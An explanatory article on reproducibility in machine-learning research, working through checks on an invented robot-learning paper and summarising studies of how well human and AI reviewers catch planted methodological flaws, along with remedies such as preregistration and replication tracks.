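Page limits constrain how much detail authors can report. In the software-defect audit, longer papers tended to have higher reproducibility scores, and the median score was 0.56 for journal papers and 0.43 for conference papers. But many short papers also scored well. NeurIPS lets authors put supporting evidence in an appendix, and they can state how they chose the reported run in one sentence.

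Companies may withhold code for legal, security or commercial reasons. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if a paper contains enough information for others to rebuild the method, secrecy gains the company only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. But a paper that shows for the first time that something is possible can be valuable even without those details. They more usefully suggest that a company can often publish the model's outputs and the scoring script, so that others can recompute the score. This would catch mistakes in scoring, though not forged outputs. Secrecy doesn't explain most missing details, since Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference between papers with and without industry authors across the seven details they tracked.

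The most sympathetic defence of leaving out details is that researchers often don't know which ones matter. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared papers with code in 48 biology software projects averaging about 19,000 lines each, and found that the most common reason for a mismatch was that the authors had considered a detail unimportant. Few people would think to report how thoroughly their software shuffled the training data, yet incomplete shuffling helped make the optimizer Sophia look faster than AdamW. Releasing the code and logs lets others find such details later. But researchers can reasonably be expected to know that the number of runs and the way they chose the winner matter.

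## How readers and reviewers can check a paper

Readers can catch many of the problems described so far without rerunning anything. Some checks take a few minutes with the PDF, while others require code, data or help from the authors. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, since they are sometimes enough.

| Step | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim | The PDF |
| 2. See whether each percentage is possible | The PDF |
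| 3. Compute an interval and a test | The PDF |
| 4. Look up the best published score for each baseline | The PDF and a literature search |
| 5. Ask how the authors chose runs and benchmarks | The appendix, and often the authors |
| 6. List what else differed between the methods | The appendix or the code |
| 7. Look for overlap between training and test | The code and data |
| 8. Ask for the raw outcomes | The authors, unless they have published them |

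This example uses an invented paper and invented numbers. In the abstract, the authors claim that a new training method "significantly outperforms the state of the art in robot manipulation and generalises to new objects". On a physical robot, the new policy put a cup on a shelf in 17 of 20 trials, and the baseline succeeded in 12 of 20. The authors also report 73% success with new cups, and a caption gives the number of trials as ten. The new policy also scores higher than the baseline on four simulated benchmarks with 500 trials each. The authors ran only their own policy on these benchmarks and copied the baseline's scores from older papers.

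### What the PDF can settle

Krishnamachari lists ten minimum requirements for a sound evaluation, starting with a hypothesis that the experiment could prove wrong, such as "our scheduler cuts the average delay when a few jobs are very long" rather than "our scheduler is better." By that standard, the invented abstract would claim only that one policy trained with the new method succeeded more often than one baseline policy at one physical task and on four simulated benchmarks, rather than make a much broader claim about robot manipulation.

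Next, the reader checks whether the percentages are possible. A success rate from 20 trials has to be a multiple of 5%, so 85% and 60% are fine. With ten trials it has to be a multiple of 10%, so the 73% for new cups can't be right as stated. Eleven successes in 15 trials would give 73.3%. The same check can reveal discarded trials. If a table lists 20 trials and a success rate of 84%, the authors may have dropped a trial, because 16 of 19 is 84.2%.

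An impossible percentage often has an innocent explanation, such as partial credit or an average over several runs. OpenVLA's score of 84.7% on one group of LIBERO tasks can't come from the usual 500 trials, because each trial changes the score by 0.2 points. Three runs of 500 could produce it, since 1,270 of 1,500 is 84.7%. The check is no use for whole percentages from 100 or more trials, or for percentages with one decimal place from 1,000 or more, because every value is then possible.

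The third step is to compute a confidence interval and a significance test. The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 95% for 17 successes in 20 trials, and from about 39% to 78% for 12 in 20. The interval for the 25-point gap runs from about −3 to 48 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16, and the new policy would have needed 19 successes to get below 0.05. The improvement on the physical robot is therefore not statistically significant at the 5% level. The simulated leads look more solid, because with 500 trials per policy, luck in the trials rarely produces a gap of more than about 6 points, and three of the four leads are larger than that.

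Then the reader searches for better published scores for the same baseline:

| Simulated benchmark | New policy | Baseline, as listed in the paper | Baseline, best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| B | 81% | 72% | 80% |
| C | 66% | 53% | 54% |
| D | 48% | 41% | 50% |

The average lead falls from 8 points to 3, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from benchmark C. If the search had found nothing better than the listed scores, all four leads would have stayed the same.

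### What needs the appendix, the code or the authors

In the appendix, the invented authors write that they tested five checkpoints on each benchmark and reported the highest score. If the five are equally good, picking the highest score adds about 1 point by luck on benchmark A, 2 on B and 2.5 on C. Subtracting these gains removes the one-point leads on A and B and cuts the lead on C from 12 points to about 9.5. If the authors had chosen the checkpoint on a validation set, the scores would need no correction.

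A paper reports that its policy leads on four benchmarks, but earlier papers on the same problem, including one by the same authors, used six. When a reader emails to ask about the other two, the authors reply that their policy lost on one and that they never ran the other. The four benchmarks now look hand-picked. If the authors had replied that the other two require a different robot, the omission wouldn't have mattered.

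A reader who lists the other differences between the methods will find more reasons to doubt the physical result. The new policy learned from 400 demonstrations and the baseline from 250, and only the new policy had a camera on the robot's wrist, so even a reliable 25-point gap would be weak evidence for the training method. On benchmark C, both policies learned from the official data and have about the same number of parameters, so the training method is still a plausible cause of the lead.

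The seventh step is to look for overlap between the training and test data. The code for benchmark C draws the two sets of starting positions separately, and a search finds no near-copies. If every test case had a near-copy in the training data, as in the SimplerEnv demonstration described earlier, the lead on C would mean very little. For the physical task, the recordings show that the "new" cups are the training cup in three other colours, so the test supports the claim "generalises to new objects" only for cups of another colour.

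Finally, the authors send a spreadsheet of every physical trial. It lists 15 trials with the new cups, including 11 successes, so the caption was out of date. It also shows that both policies started from the same 20 arrangements, which allows a paired test. Both policies succeeded from 11 arrangements, only the new policy from 6, only the baseline from 1, and neither from 2. This test gives a p-value of 0.125.

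No set of raw outcomes could have made this gap significant. Even in the most favourable case, where the new policy succeeds everywhere the baseline does and in five more places, the p-value is 0.06. The dates in the spreadsheet are more informative, because they show that the authors ran all the baseline's trials on Monday and all the new policy's on Thursday. A change in the lighting or the setup could therefore explain part of the gap.

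### What only a rerun can settle

| Open question | Smallest useful rerun |
|---|---|
| Is the physical gap real? | About 47 trials per policy, in random order, if the true rates are 60% and 85%, or about 290 if they are 70% and 80% |
| Did the training method cause it? | Train the baseline on all 400 demonstrations with a wrist camera, and test it alongside the other two policies |
| Does the lead on benchmark C belong to the method or to one lucky policy? | About five seeds per method, if seeds vary by 5 points |

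The evidence so far supports this claim: "One policy trained with the new method probably beats the best published version of the baseline on benchmark C, by 3 to 16 points. In a small physical test, the new policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the baseline in 12 of 20, but the new policy had more training data and an extra camera." That is a respectable first result, and the paper could have reported it in those words.

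### Why a warning sign isn't proof

In the invented paper, the routine phrase about the best checkpoint weakened the claim more than the impossible 73%, which looked like the most damning problem but was a mistake in a caption.

Warning signs are also common in sound papers. Suppose 20 papers in 100 have badly inflated results, and 12 of those 20 omit the trial count, as do 24 of the other 80. Only a third of the 36 papers that omit it have badly inflated results. A reader who finds a warning sign should run the next check or ask the authors a specific question, such as which trials a reported success rate came from, rather than accuse them publicly.

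A paper can pass all eight checks and still be wrong, for example because a bug in the scoring script raises the new method's score.

### How many flaws reviewers find

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. This was a single experiment, and reviewers may do better with other kinds of flaw.

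Detection rates were higher but still low in three trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). At a general medical journal, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the largest trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

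Language models now find far more planted errors than they used to. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had an AI model insert 180 errors into copies of 15 recent machine-learning papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given 978 lines of instructions, found 81.1% of them. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which checks calculations with software and reads the cited papers, found 76.7%. Two smaller open models tuned for reviewing found less than 3%, so knowing that an AI reviewed a paper is of little use without knowing which system it was. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

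Zubeldia and colleagues planted objective mistakes, such as a swapped digit, a dropped term in an equation, or an abstract that contradicts the results. These are easier to pin down than most shortcuts. A badly tuned baseline, for example, leaves no contradiction in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Many of the shortcuts in machine-learning papers are also omissions, such as an unreported number of runs.

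It is less clear whether AI help improves real reviews. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. About 27% of papers were successful under each policy. Reviewers under the limited policy could use a model only to understand a paper or polish their writing, and could not ask it for weaknesses. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a model anyway. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether AI can help reviewers find flaws.

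An experiment at the 2026 NeurIPS conference addresses that question more directly. It randomly assigns reviewers to no AI help, open-ended help or structured help, and senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in. The experiment was still running when *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) described it in May.

### Tampered ML

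Judging whether an experiment can support its claim is harder than spotting a wrong digit. In October 2026, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues tested language models on this judgment in *Tampered ML* by asking them to choose the sounder of two experimental designs.

The source material was 981 papers that three leading conferences had chosen for talks or special mention. For each pair, a language model wrote a description of one experiment, typically about 1,050 words long, then added one methodological flaw to a copy, usually by changing about 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed experiment varied something else along with the method under test. Other edits gave one method more tuning or chose a metric that didn't match the claim.

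The researchers used further model calls to check that the original description was faithful to the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that the wording didn't reveal which version was edited. They also removed pairs that were easy for several models, leaving 1,858 pairs.

Each model compared every pair twice, with the designs in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the declined pairs count as errors. The older Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single comparisons, but did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

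A real reviewer sees only one version of a paper. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately from 0 to 100, every model did worse than when it compared two designs side by side. Opus 5 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%.

The models often gave persuasive reasons for choosing the flawed design. One noticed that the captions in a tampered experiment leaked some information about the answers, but preferred that design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Another objected to excluding failures from a win rate when the original design came first, but praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect of interest when the original came second. Models also treated common practice as proof of validity, or repeated the justification in the tampered text.

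Models often detect the relevant flaw but give it too little weight. Their scores on a harder subset rose when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and rose again when told the type of flaw as well. Earlier work cited by *FLAWS* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which did better when told to look for errors than when told to review a paper. Readers who use a model to check a paper should therefore ask about one shortcut at a time, such as whether the baseline received the same tuning, instead of asking "Is this experiment sound?", which invites a fluent defence of the paper's methods. They should also verify the model's answers in the text.

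The benchmark itself contains errors. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs and judged 166 to have a real and important flaw. Difficult pairs were overrepresented in that sample, and adjusting for this gives an estimate of 86% for the whole benchmark. Many of the flaws the reviewers rejected were defensible choices, so even a perfect judge would probably score below 100%, and Opus 5's score of 77.9% is closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

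Before learning which design was the original, these reviewers chose it 59% of the time, chose the tampered one 35% of the time and were unsure the rest of the time. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a human score, because the sample was unusually hard and the exercise was meant to check the labels. Still, the results suggest that many of these flaws are hard for trained people to spot too.

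### What conferences and benchmark owners can do

Four remedies would prevent some of these problems or correct them after publication.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence that it helps | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's owner runs the tests | Staff, computing and robots for every entry | Individual leaderboards | In use on some benchmarks |
| Preregistration | Planning time for authors | Comparisons of studies in other fields | Proposed for experiments with AI agents |
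| Replication | A second experiment | Direct tests of published claims | Official track at NeurIPS 2026 |
| Refutation track | Time for critics and reviewers | Individual cases | Proposed |

NVIDIA runs every test for RoboLab-120, and ARC Prize runs its own verified tests. This prevents the unfinished comparisons that affected RoboArena. But readers have to trust the benchmark's owner, which may enter its own models, as NVIDIA does, or let companies test many private variants, as Chatbot Arena did. Owner-run tests work best when the owner also limits each team's attempts and publishes every result.

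*Preregistration* means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, June 2026) proposes it for studies that treat language models like participants in a psychology experiment. These studies cost little to repeat and have no standard setup, so researchers can easily try many versions and report one. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether language models show *anchoring*, a tendency to drift towards a number they have just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect.

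Under Vaccaro's template, researchers name the exact model version, give the full text of every prompt, and choose the main outcome and the rules for excluding answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can leave some decisions until later if they state the rule in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. They can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

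Vaccaro argues that preregistration makes sense even for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without disclosing them. Researchers could still run every version first and register the best one, but they would have to lie about their earlier tests when filling in the preregistration template. Publishing code isn't a substitute, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the earlier ones.

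The evidence that preregistration helps comes from other fields, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers may also preregister different kinds of studies, which could produce it too. For physical robots, writing a one-page plan would take very little time compared with running the trials. In the invented paper, a plan could have set in advance the six benchmarks, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the number of trials with new cups.

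Replication takes more work, but it tests the claim itself. In a project cited by Vaccaro, researchers repeated a set of psychology studies, 97% of which had reported significant results. Only 36% of the replications found significant results, and the effects were about half as large. A failed replication can also result from the second team's mistakes, so it needs the same scrutiny as the original study.

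Machine learning has had an annual reproducibility challenge since 2018, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track of the 2026 conference. The track accepts both successful and failed replications, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reviews the papers, which do not appear in the main NeurIPS proceedings.

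Replication doesn't catch every flaw in a paper. In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences also need a place for papers that challenge earlier ones, including those whose numbers are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. Under their proposal, researchers whose work is criticised could take part in the review. Conferences can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance, and critics often turn to social media, where their claims aren't independently checked.

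Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a researcher who found that the baseline for a new optimizer was badly tuned, but reported it only on Twitter because they thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper had received 2% as many citations as the original. These cases show why a prominent venue for critiques might help, but not how often critics would use it or whether readers would notice.

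No major machine-learning conference appears to have adopted a track for refutations by late 2026. NeurIPS (2026) added "Negative Results" as a type of main-track paper, with a high bar for significance and originality. The examples it gives are broad findings, such as a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. A critic who has rerun a particular paper's experiments can now use the reproducibility track, but one who accepts the numbers and disputes the conclusion still has no dedicated place to publish.
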